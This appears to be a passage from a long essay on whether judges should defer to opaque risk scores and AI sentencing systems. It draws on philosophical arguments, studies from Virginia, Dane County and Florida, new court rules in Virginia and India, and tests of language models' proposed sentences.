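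Without opening the system, testers can report its accuracy separately for women, people over sixty, first offenders and other groups, and check it again every year. A judge who has those figures is much better informed than one who has only the average. However, they cover only the groups that somebody thought to test, and the more precisely a tester describes a defendant, the fewer matching past cases there are to count.

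The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to the idea that an authority's view should replace one's own. She argues that a person who gives up all her own reasons cannot notice when the authority has gone badly wrong. If a bedridden man of ninety receives a risk score of ten, a judge should suspect that somebody entered the wrong file, but she can do so only if she has kept her own view of the case. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers.

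Raz had partly allowed for Lackey's objection. Someone who adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction can tell the answer is wrong without redoing the sum. A judge can likewise reject clear mistakes of this kind and defer in every other case, but only after reading the file. The objection therefore doesn't rule out deference altogether.

Raz also thought that it is sometimes more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious candidate. If punishing someone is also such a decision, a system would not have authority over a judge's sentence even if it improved her forecasts. Whether punishment belongs in this category depends on what courts owe to offenders and the public, which a later section discusses.

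### From a forecast to a punishment

The numbered argument ends with a belief about what the defendant will do. Justifying a prison term takes a further step, and Durán himself doesn't think reliability is enough for it. In 2021, he and the ethicist Karin Jongsma argued that reliable results from a medical program are necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on them.

Suppose a program correctly gives each of ten men a 60 per cent chance of reoffending. The best guess about each man is that he will reoffend, but a court that jails all ten on that basis will jail about four who would not have. How certain a judge must be before jailing someone depends on how bad it is to jail a man who would not reoffend and how bad it is to release one who would. The program's accuracy does not determine how bad either mistake is.

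An old puzzle in the philosophy of evidence also suggests that the gap isn't only about probabilities. In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed the fence. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, yet almost nobody thinks the organisers should win a lawsuit against him on that evidence alone, since none of it is about him in particular. Many people feel a similar unease about a man who gets an extra year because people like him often reoffend, and raising the odds to 90 per cent doesn't entirely remove it.

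Supporters of risk scores can reply that the rodeo case is about liability, whereas at sentencing the court already knows that the defendant did something wrong. If his crime deserves anything from two to four years, using a forecast to place him within that range doesn't punish an innocent man. This reply is fair as long as the range comes from what he deserves, but it is much weaker where the law allows anything from probation to seventeen years, as it did for Loomis.

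### When an override helps

A judge who keeps the final say can follow the system most of the time and override it when she thinks it is wrong. An invented example shows that this often fails to combine the strengths of the judge and the system.

A judge and a system each predict, yes or no, whether each of the same 100 defendants will be arrested again. The system is right in 70 cases and the judge in 60, and they disagree in 30. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system's lead of ten correct predictions must come from those 30 cases, so it is right in 20 of them and the judge in 10. In the other 70 cases, they are both right in 50 and both wrong in 20.

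| What the judge does in the 30 disagreements | Correct predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 70 |
| Always follows her own view | 60 |
| Overrides in 15 cases at random | 65 on average |
| Overrides in 14 cases, and is right in 6 of them | 68 |
| Overrides in 10 cases, and is right in 6 of them | 72 |
| Overrides in exactly the 10 cases where she is right | 80 |

Each override gains or loses one correct answer, so overriding helps only if the judge is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. She is right in one in three disagreements overall, so whatever prompts her to override must be more than twice as common among the disagreements she gets right as among those she gets wrong. Suppose she overrides when she feels certain. In the fourth row of the table, she feels certain in 6 of her 10 right cases (60 per cent) and 8 of her 20 wrong ones (40 per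 cent), so she does worse than if she had never overridden. In the fifth row, the rates are 60 and 20 per cent, and she does slightly better than if she had never overridden.

Raz used the same reasoning to defend his view that directives replace reasons. A person who overrules an authority whenever he disagrees with it does only as well as he would have without it.

If a judge can't see the system's reasons, her most promising reason to depart from its recommendation is a fact that the system doesn't have. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the formula, even without knowing how it works. A judge who learns that a burglar has since had a disabling stroke is in the same position.

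Facts as decisive as a broken leg are rare, though, and opacity makes it harder to adjust for lesser ones. Suppose the judge hears that the defendant has stopped drinking and wants to lower her estimate of his risk. If the program asks about alcohol, the score may already reflect his sobriety, and she would be counting it twice. To avoid this, she needs to know what information the program uses. A list of inputs would help her a good deal, even if the weights stayed secret.

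A judge can also learn which kinds of case the system handles badly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 defendants are unusual in some way she can recognise, and that they account for 8 of the 30 disagreements. If she is right in 6 of those 8, she gets 74 cases correct by overriding the system only in those 8. But it is hard for her to find out that she does better on unusual defendants. She would need a record of her predictions and the outcomes, and for the people she jails, she can't record an outcome until they are released.

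### What judges have done with risk scores

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to divert many low-risk nonviolent felons from jail and prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders, but judges kept the final say. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. The two groups were otherwise very similar, but those just on the low-risk side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

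So the scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it, which looks much more like taking advice than deferring. Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders the policy covered with offenders it didn't, before and after it began. Overall, nonviolent offenders went to prison about as often and for about as long as before, because longer sentences for some cancelled out shorter ones for others. There was no robust evidence that nonviolent offenders reoffended less, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

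Judges regularly gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores recommended. Those scores were high because youth is one of the best predictors of crime. The policy still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

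In the example of the 100 predictions, each of these young defendants who reoffended would count as a mistake by the judge. But a judge who thinks youth lessens blame may agree entirely with the forecast and still pass the shorter sentence. As Stevenson and Doleac point out, studies that treat each departure from a score as a prediction error will exaggerate how badly judges predict.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, but they did find one in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Disparities grew there partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. Similarly, the economist Alex Albright found that recommendations for leniency in bail decisions widened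 the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. In both cases, the discretion to depart from the score benefited white defendants.

Judges can also use the scores to defend decisions they already wanted to make. Virginia designed its score for sex offenders so that it could only lengthen sentences, yet their sentences fell on average after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac tentatively suggest that a low score protected lenient judges from blame if the person offended again. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large American criminal courts, found the reverse in pretrial hearings, where judges cited scores selectively to justify harsh measures. A judge who uses a score this way is neither deferring to it nor really taking its advice.

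#### A randomised trial

Comparisons of this kind always leave some doubt that the score made the difference. Kosuke Imai and colleagues removed most of that doubt with an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first court appearance there, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home on a written promise to return (a signature bond) or must first deposit cash. The researchers randomly chose which cases the judge would see with a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses criminal history and age to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

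Their first report, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In the later analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared those decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which they could calculate even when the judge had not seen them.

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
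|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA harsher than the judge | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Without the PSA, the judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation cut this to about 25 per cent, whereas a judge who deferred to it would have brought the figure close to zero.

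Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA did not change how often the judge was right. They counted cash bail as correct if the person would otherwise have missed court or offended, and a signature bond as correct if not. They couldn't observe what everyone would have done without cash bail, but because chance decided which cases got the PSA, they could still estimate its effect on the error rate. The PSA's recommendations alone would have been worse than the judge at identifying people who would miss court or commit violent crimes, largely because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

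These results count against the second premise of the argument for deference, at least in this courtroom. The invented example gave the system an advantage of ten cases in a hundred, but in Dane County the judge did better. This doesn't show that the judge was better at estimating risk, because the formula behind the recommendation also reflects how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate, and a more tolerant setting would have led it to recommend cash bail less often. The data were also interim figures from one county. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a second trial of the PSA, in Utah, for which the researchers collected all the information the judges had, including the sworn statements that explain each arrest. That should make it easier to tell whether judges have useful information that the formula leaves out.

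*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges don't seem to defer entirely to risk scores very often. But the tools in Virginia and Dane County are simple formulas with few factors, and judges have had years to form a view of them. Judges may be less independent of a language model that writes several fluent pages on why a defendant should get four years.

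#### Whether explanations help

Explaining a system to judges may not help them tell when to override it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reviews experiments outside the courts with mixed results. In one, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept a program's advice whether it was right or wrong. Later work suggests that people do better when the explanation gives them something they can check, such as a source.

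In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American volunteers, none of them judges, to decide whether to parole people whose details came from COMPAS records in Florida. Each volunteer decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the system was. The researchers had invented the recommendations and the charts, and arranged for the advice to be right exactly half the time.

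Advice of that quality is worthless, and a volunteer who ignored it would have agreed with it in about 50 per cent of cases. The volunteers agreed with it in 59 per cent, so it had some influence on them. With the chart, agreement was 57 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. Among the people refused parole, the share who had in fact reoffended rose from 45 per cent without advice to 63 per cent with the chart, though Daish and colleagues can't say why.

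Their main claim is that the charts made people fairer. The average gap between a volunteer's accuracy on Black and on white candidates fell from about 27 percentage points when volunteers worked alone to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. But small samples produce large gaps by luck. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time for both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of cases wouldn't matter, yet the fall they found is close to what luck alone would produce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether explanations reduce bias. It also doesn't show whether a judge would benefit from reasons for the advice in a particular case, because the chart described only the system's general bias.

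### Rules that require a human to decide

Lawmakers and courts have mostly answered these worries by insisting that a human make the decision. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has written guidelines for courts that aim to make AI strengthen "human-led justice", according to the UN Innovation Network's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles, stress human oversight, and were officially launched on 4 December 2025. The guidelines are advice, and UNESCO has no power to enforce them. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI similarly call for guaranteed access to a human judge.

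Virginia went further and passed a statute in 2025. Its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The bill that the legislature first approved, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), barred anyone from making a decision on bail, sentencing or parole "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. The governor proposed changes, and the Virginia General Assembly's final Act omits those words and instead forbids making such a decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".

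The earlier wording was aimed at deference. A judge could easily have evaded it by naming some second consideration, but a defendant could at least have argued that the judge had relied on the tool alone. The final wording rules out delegation and little else. A judge who reads the recommendation, agrees without further thought and signs the order has certainly been involved. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) also says that the judge or other responsible official "shall" make the decision, and a lawyer might argue that a judge who only signs hasn't made one. The section lets defendants raise any objection the law already permits, but it doesn't require anyone to tell them how the tool works.

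India's proposed rules are more demanding. The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* for comment in June 2026. The draft would keep AI in a purely assistive role and leave all questions of law, fact and justice to judges. It would also restrict systems that nobody can explain where a person's liberty is at stake, and an official who made a plainly wrong decision could not use the system's opacity as a defence. Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* reports that the draft bars AI from deciding cases, bail or the credibility of witnesses. The Gujarat High Court already has its own policy, which keeps AI out of adjudication, bail and sentencing, according to the Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*.

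The Indian draft requires judges to treat AI output as advisory and to take reasonable care to verify it before using it. This works well for a legal citation, which a clerk can look up, but nobody can look up whether a man will commit a burglary in the next two years. For such a prediction, a judge can verify only that the inputs are correct and that the system has a good record, which is roughly what Durán and Formanek would have her rely on. The draft also lets an official skip verification if he records his reasons in writing.

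In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began trying out a program that recommends sentences for certain offences. The judge has the final say and may accept or change the recommendation. A recommended sentence goes well beyond a risk score, because somebody has already decided how much each feature of the offence should count. A judge who defers to the program does so on what the offender deserves as well as on what he might do.

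The value of giving a human the final say depends on how she uses it. Ben-Michael and colleagues' results suggest that Dane County would have made more mistakes without the judge. In Virginia, judges' discretion protected young people from sentences that many would think too harsh, but in some courts it also favoured white defendants. None of these rules would have revealed this racial pattern. Lumbroso points out that Virginia didn't require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern was discovered only when economists studied thousands of cases together.

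It would be better for courts to ask judges for reasons both when they follow a recommendation and when they depart from it. Asking only when they depart would make agreement easier and push busy judges towards deference. Lumbroso proposes, for AI systems in general, that whoever makes an important choice should record what would have changed it. A judge might write that she would have ordered probation if the score had been five, or that the offence was too violent for probation, whatever the score. A defence lawyer could compare that statement with the judge's other sentences without knowing how the program works.

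## The argument that an opaque system may give better sentences

The argument for deference applied only to forecasts of reoffending, and the judge still chose the sentence. Some philosophers think a computer could also choose the sentence, and do it better than a judge. If they are right, a defendant who insists on an explanation may receive a less just sentence.

### Thomsen's argument

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, imagines a program that takes in the facts of a case and returns a sentence, say four months in prison, which the court then ordinarily carries out. His argument, slightly shortened, is:

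1. A properly designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. We have a moral reason to use whichever sentencing method comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So we have a moral reason to use such a system.
4. If there is a reason in favour of a method and all else is equal, we ought to use it.
5. So, all else equal, we ought to use such a system.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is qualified by "all else equal", so someone could accept every step and still think that a loss of privacy or transparency outweighs the gain.

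One objection to the first premise is that every case is unique. Thomsen replies that a case has endless features, such as the victim's favourite breakfast cereal, and hardly any bear on the sentence. A theory of just sentencing specifies which ones do, and a programmer can include those. If a feature calls for judgement, such as whether there were mitigating circumstances, a human judge can decide and enter the answer. He thinks people are bad at weighing the features against one another. They rely on mental shortcuts and rationalise the result afterwards, whereas a computer can combine dozens of factors in the same way every time.

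This leaves people with a good deal of influence. Prosecutors would still choose the charge and judges supply many of the inputs. If two judges disagree about whether a burglar's remorse is genuine, they will enter different answers and the program will return different sentences.

Thomsen wants people to write the system's rules by hand, starting from an ethical theory, rather than build it with machine learning. Machine learning works well when people know the right answers for past cases. A program can learn to forecast rain, for example, from records of days when it did and didn't fall. Court records show which sentences judges passed, but not whether those sentences were just. Thomsen thinks courts punish too harshly, often dramatically so, and that a program trained on their records would at best repeat the injustice a little more efficiently.

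His argument therefore gives less support to opaque systems than it first appears to. He expects the public to be able to read the rules, as they can read sentencing guidelines now. The rules might be too complicated for anyone to grasp as a whole, but he points out that a judge who applied the same theory would face the same complexity. Anyone defending a neural network this way has to show that it would come closer to the just sentence than both judges and handwritten rules do.

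The first premise depends on what "properly designed" means. If it means that the system's sentences are just, the premise is true by definition but is no evidence about any program a government might build. If it means that competent people would build the system under normal political conditions, the premise is a prediction, and Thomsen himself is pessimistic about it. He worries about penal populism, in which politicians win votes by appealing to an uninformed public appetite for punishment. In some countries judges use their discretion to soften the resulting laws. Replacing the judges with a program would end this, and the same politicians would have a say in the program's rules. He concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory but that we ought not to try it.

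### How far judges differ

The best evidence that judges could sentence better is how much they disagree. If one judge would give a man three years and another would give him eight, at least one of them is probably far from the just sentence, whatever it is.

Some researchers measure how much judges disagree by giving them the same file. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent identical presentence reports to 50 American federal judges. In 16 of 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years in prison and a $65,000 fine. In 1981, Kevin Clancy and colleagues gave 16 invented cases to 208 federal judges, who unanimously favoured prison in only three. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein revisited these answers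 in *Noise* (2021). The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

A judge reading an invented file doesn't see the defendant or hear from the lawyers, and knows that nobody will go to prison. Other researchers have therefore studied real sentences from courts that assign cases to judges at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should receive a similar mix, so a lasting difference in average sentence must come from the judges. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) found that two typical federal judges in the same court differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, in the years just before the federal sentencing guidelines took effect. Under the mandatory guidelines the gap fell to about 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. Crystal Yang later studied nearly 400,000 defendants and found that a relatively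 harsh judge added 2.8 months to a sentence before the guidelines became advisory in 2005, and roughly twice that afterwards.

These gaps are much smaller than those in the paper exercises, partly because they are differences between judges' averages. One judge may be hard on drug dealers and lenient with fraudsters, while her colleague does the opposite. Their averages could be identical even though they would disagree about nearly every defendant. The random-assignment studies miss this kind of disagreement, so they understate how much a sentence depends on the judge.

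The federal guidelines reduced the differences between judges' sentences without an opaque system. Judges' inconsistency is a reason to consider firmer rules, but not a reason to prefer rules that nobody can inspect.

Consistency is also not the same as justice. For a group of similar cases, the average squared distance from the just sentence has two parts:

average squared error = (average sentence − just sentence)² + variance of the sentences

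Suppose the just sentence for a certain burglary is three years, and judges give five years on average with a standard deviation of two. Their mean squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. A program that always gives five years has an error of 4, half that of the judges, although every sentence it gives is two years too long. A program that always gives seven years is just as consistent, but its error is 16, twice that of the judges.

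On this measure Thomsen is slightly too dismissive of machine learning. A program that copied the judges' average would repeat their harshness but remove their inconsistency, which is a gain. But every burglar who would have drawn a more lenient judge than average would serve longer. Someone who thinks it much worse to punish too much than too little could reasonably prefer the inconsistent judges.

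### What to measure a sentence against

In the burglary example I assumed a just sentence of three years. In a real case nobody can look up the just sentence, and nothing that happens after a six-year sentence shows that it should have been four. A forecast of reoffending is easier to check, because researchers can wait two years and see whether the person is arrested again. Arrest is an imperfect sign of crime, but researchers can at least test the forecast against it.

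Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, sets aside bias, secrecy and cost, and asks how anyone could tell which of two sentencing programs performs better. He considers three criteria and concludes that none can be used in most realistic cases.

One way to compare sentencing programs is to prefer the one whose sentences are closer to those that human judges would pass. This is easy to measure, but it treats judges as infallible. If a judge's prejudice turns a six-month sentence into eight months, a program that correctly gives six months is scored as wrong. By this measure, no program could sentence better than a judge, whereas doctors hope that programs will read scans better than radiologists do.

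Another option is to prefer the program whose sentences best fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is correct in principle, but philosophers don't agree on the best theory, and the leading ones are too vague to determine an exact sentence. Theories based on the effects of punishment can rarely establish whether six months or seven would do more good. According to theories of desert, worse crimes should receive heavier punishments and equally bad crimes should receive equal ones. This ranks punishments but doesn't set their size, so a scale with a maximum of five years fits these theories as well as one with a maximum of fifty.

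Many of these theorists agree that courts now punish too much, so the last yardstick favours the more lenient program. This works if one program is more lenient for every offender, but Ryberg gives an example in which neither is. One program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, and the other gives them 4, 3 and 9. The second imposes less prison in total but is harsher on two of the three. Even if all six sentences are too long, theories of desert offer no agreed way to choose between the two programs. Courts are most likely to be comparing programs like these, because a government would hardly consider one that departed far from current practice.

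Ryberg describes a related dilemma for anyone who trains a sentencing program on examples. Governments might accept a program trained on real court decisions, but it would not clearly be a moral improvement. Training the program on ideal sentences might produce an improvement that no government would adopt. The desert theorist Andreas von Hirsch, for instance, argued that prison terms should seldom exceed five years, even for the most serious crimes.

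Thomsen has an answer to disagreement between theories. He suggests running several of them at once and weighting each by how likely it is to be true. Suppose we give one theory a 45 per cent chance of being true, a second 30 per cent and a third 25 per cent, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days.

A better version, he says, would count excessive punishment as worse than excessive leniency, since many theories do. The method is clever, but it needs a number for each theory, and Ryberg says the theories can't yet provide one. Somebody must also choose the probabilities. If we swap the first and third probabilities, the sentence rises to about 122 days, and the offender spends three more weeks in prison because the programmers are more confident in one moral theory and less confident in another.

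The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao has argued that critics should compare computers with the courts we have, instead of with an ideal that no court has reached. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter written partly in reply to him, objects that we can't call a change an improvement unless we know what ideal it is supposed to approach. I think this is too strict. People whose theories of punishment differ on how long a robber should serve can still agree that neither his race nor the luck of which judge he draws should affect his sentence. A program that removed those influences and changed nothing else would be an improvement under any of their theories.

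A defence lawyer can test a system, as suggested earlier, by changing an irrelevant fact and asking again. This can expose a bad system, but passing the test doesn't show that a system is good, because a program that gave every offender ten years would also pass.

Keeping a judge in charge doesn't remove the difficulty. Ryberg (2024) points out in *Artificial intelligence at sentencing* that a court that uses a program only for advice still has to ask whether the advice leads to better sentences, and it can't answer without the same missing standard for what makes one sentence better than another.

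### Language models as judges

Researchers have started to compare large language models with judges.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had already run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model act more like the judges, with little success.

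Posner described further experiments in a lecture in April 2026. In one, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner didn't take this as a reason to replace judges. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. He also said models learn from the official reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of how judges decide.

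These results favour the models on a question with a correct legal answer. A court deciding whether a conviction was lawful should ignore how likeable the defendant is, but a sentencing judge has to consider the offender's character, so ignoring it may be a fault. The result for the judges also comes from only 31 people, about eight for each of the four versions of the case.

Exam results are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports how three models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90. GPT-4.1 was over 97 per cent accurate at extracting formal details such as dates and parties, but all three models were poor at analysing the substance of a case. The examiners noticed that the best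 model's draft judgments could look professional to non-experts. A judge short of time might overrate such a draft.

#### Bias in proposed sentences

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test that concerns sentencing itself. It took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, had 16 models propose prison terms, and then changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced about 177,000 versions of the cases.

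When the models were set to be as predictable as possible, changing a fact of this kind altered the sentence in more than 15 per cent of judgments on average. Some of those changes were probably noise, since a language model can give two answers to the same question even on that setting, so Hu and colleagues also looked for changes that consistently went one way. Fourteen of the 15 models tested on this setting showed more of these than chance would explain. Where a defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, and people registered as rural residents tended to get longer ones. Other researchers have found the same patterns in human courts' decisions. The tests of the models show that the influences are probably real, but not that each one is large.

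The models' proposals also differed from the real sentences by an average of about 65 months, and the average error was 219 per cent of the real sentence. A proposal shorter than the real sentence can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, so the models must have been far harsher than the courts in at least some cases. That would be alarming on almost any theory of punishment, and especially on the view that courts are already too harsh.

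The models that came closest to the real sentences were also the most biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn the courts' prejudices along with everything else in their decisions. This is what Ryberg's objection to using judges as the standard would lead us to expect. A developer who chose among these models by how well they matched past sentences would tend to pick a more biased one and report it as an improvement.

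A much smaller experiment shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as bias. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, asked five models to sentence someone who had stolen from patients, and described the thief as either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more. Three other models showed small differences in both directions, and Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a usable answer. Liu treats a longer sentence for the doctor as a distortion caused by prestige. A judge might reply that patients trust a doctor more and that betraying this trust is worse. The experiment used one story and ten answers per version, so it can't establish much about any model. In another case, the models rated how likely they were to impose a death sentence, and some models' ratings varied widely from one run to the next, between 3 and 9 out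 of 10.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and newer ones may do better. Hu and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models that do not reason step by step before answering. But among the models they tried, the newer and larger ones were not noticeably less biased.

### Whether accuracy requires opacity

People who defend opaque systems often assume that the most accurate system will be too complex for anyone to understand. Ryberg quotes the computer scientist David Gunning and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. If so, a court that insists on an interpretable model gives up some accuracy. Nearly all the evidence on this trade-off concerns forecasts of reoffending, because nobody can measure how accurate a sentence is.

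#### COMPAS and two facts

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had collected for its audit. They recruited several hundred people online, few of whom were likely to know much about criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants that gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years.

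| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Assuming that nobody will be arrested again | about 55% |
| One volunteer, on average | about 62% |
| COMPAS | about 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 volunteers | about 67% |
| A formula using only age and number of previous convictions | about 67% |

Ryberg notes that COMPAS, which by this account draws on 137 features, did no better than a formula with two. The company disputes the figure of 137, but even six inputs would be more than the formula needed. The formula is also simple enough to print on a card. The court therefore doesn't seem to have gained any accuracy by using a system that Loomis couldn't inspect.

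Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, then changed some of the conditions. Dressel and Farid had told the volunteers after each answer whether it was right, which helped them learn how common reoffending was. Judges get no such feedback. When Lin and colleagues withheld it, people did worse. They fell especially far behind the tool on violent crime, where it was right in nearly 90 per cent of cases and they were right in about 60. The algorithms also did better than people when both had more facts.

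The figure of 90 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Only about one in nine of the Florida defendants was arrested for a violent crime within two years, so a rule that predicted no violence from anyone would have been right about 89 per cent of the time and would have identified no violent offenders. The volunteers scored badly mainly because they expected far too much violence. Lin and colleagues give a good reason to trust formulas over unaided guesses, but not to prefer a secret or complicated formula to a simple one.

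#### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the supposed trade-off is largely a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that when data come in a table of meaningful facts, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a computer found in the Florida data. It predicts a new arrest for

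- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences,
- anyone with more than three earlier offences,

and predicts no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS.

In Ryberg's summary, Rudin also argued that opaque models are so common because companies have a commercial incentive to build needlessly complicated models and many organisations lack staff who know how to build interpretable ones. She proposed a rule of thumb that nobody should use an opaque model for a serious decision if an interpretable one performs equally well, and said she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model.

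Extra complexity may not help here, because whether a man is arrested again depends on the friends he meets, whether he finds work, and where the police happen to patrol. His age and record contain only limited information about any of this. Once a simple formula has used that information, a neural network given the same facts can add little to its predictions.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could improve forecasts of reoffending by drawing on its general knowledge. The researchers first made forecasts from the recorded facts about each defendant, using a standard statistical method, and then found that the model's predictions explained none of the remaining differences. When asked for one-sentence explanations, the model mostly cited past arrests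 and convictions, which did not predict reoffending in that group of defendants. It seems to have applied a rule that is generally sensible but did not hold for these defendants.

#### Whole case files

These results come from short tables and may not apply to a system that reads everything in a case file. Rudin's claim is about data that somebody has already organised into meaningful facts. A case file contains witness statements, psychiatric reports and letters from employers, and neural networks are much better than simple formulas at handling such text.

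Suppose two 30-year-old men each have three convictions for theft. One stole three times in one month, nine years ago, during a breakdown from which he recovered. The other has stolen every few years since he was 18. A formula that uses only age and number of convictions gives them the same score, whereas a system that reads the files could tell them apart. The makers of the formula could add the time since the last offence, but only if they thought of it, and the next file might contain some other relevant fact that the formula leaves out.

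The 2026 experiment with GPT-4o-mini leaves open the possibility that reading whole files makes forecasts of reoffending more accurate. Its researchers noted that the defendants' information was already in standard columns, so the model had little chance to help by turning text into usable facts. None of the studies discussed here confirms or rules out this possibility.

A court might also get much of the benefit without an opaque forecast. A language model could extract relevant facts from the file, citing the page for each, and an interpretable model could turn those facts into a score. The defence could check the facts against the file and follow the arithmetic. The Polish exam suggests that language models already extract details well. The method would still miss anything that nobody had told the language model to look for, such as a tone in the letters that predicts trouble.

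A system that reads more also takes in more information that a court ought to ignore. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the defendant's wealth had a statistically significant effect on the sentences given by 10 of 13 models. A points card with no entry for wealth can't count it directly, although some of the facts it does count may be associated with wealth.

### If the conflict is real

Suppose a network that reads whole files predicts reoffending correctly for 80 defendants in 100, while the best interpretable model is correct for only 70. Rudin's rule of thumb does not apply here, because it covers only models that perform equally well. Ryberg and Thomas Søbirk Petersen discussed her argument and the wider conflict in *Sentencing and the Conflict between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency* (2022).

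If the conflict is real, choosing transparency harms particular people. In some of the ten extra mistakes, a court would lock up a defendant who would not have reoffended. In others, it would release someone who then hurt somebody. Both the prisoner and the victim could ask why the court chose a less accurate method. People's right to understand decisions may be a good answer, but it has to be good enough to justify those harms.

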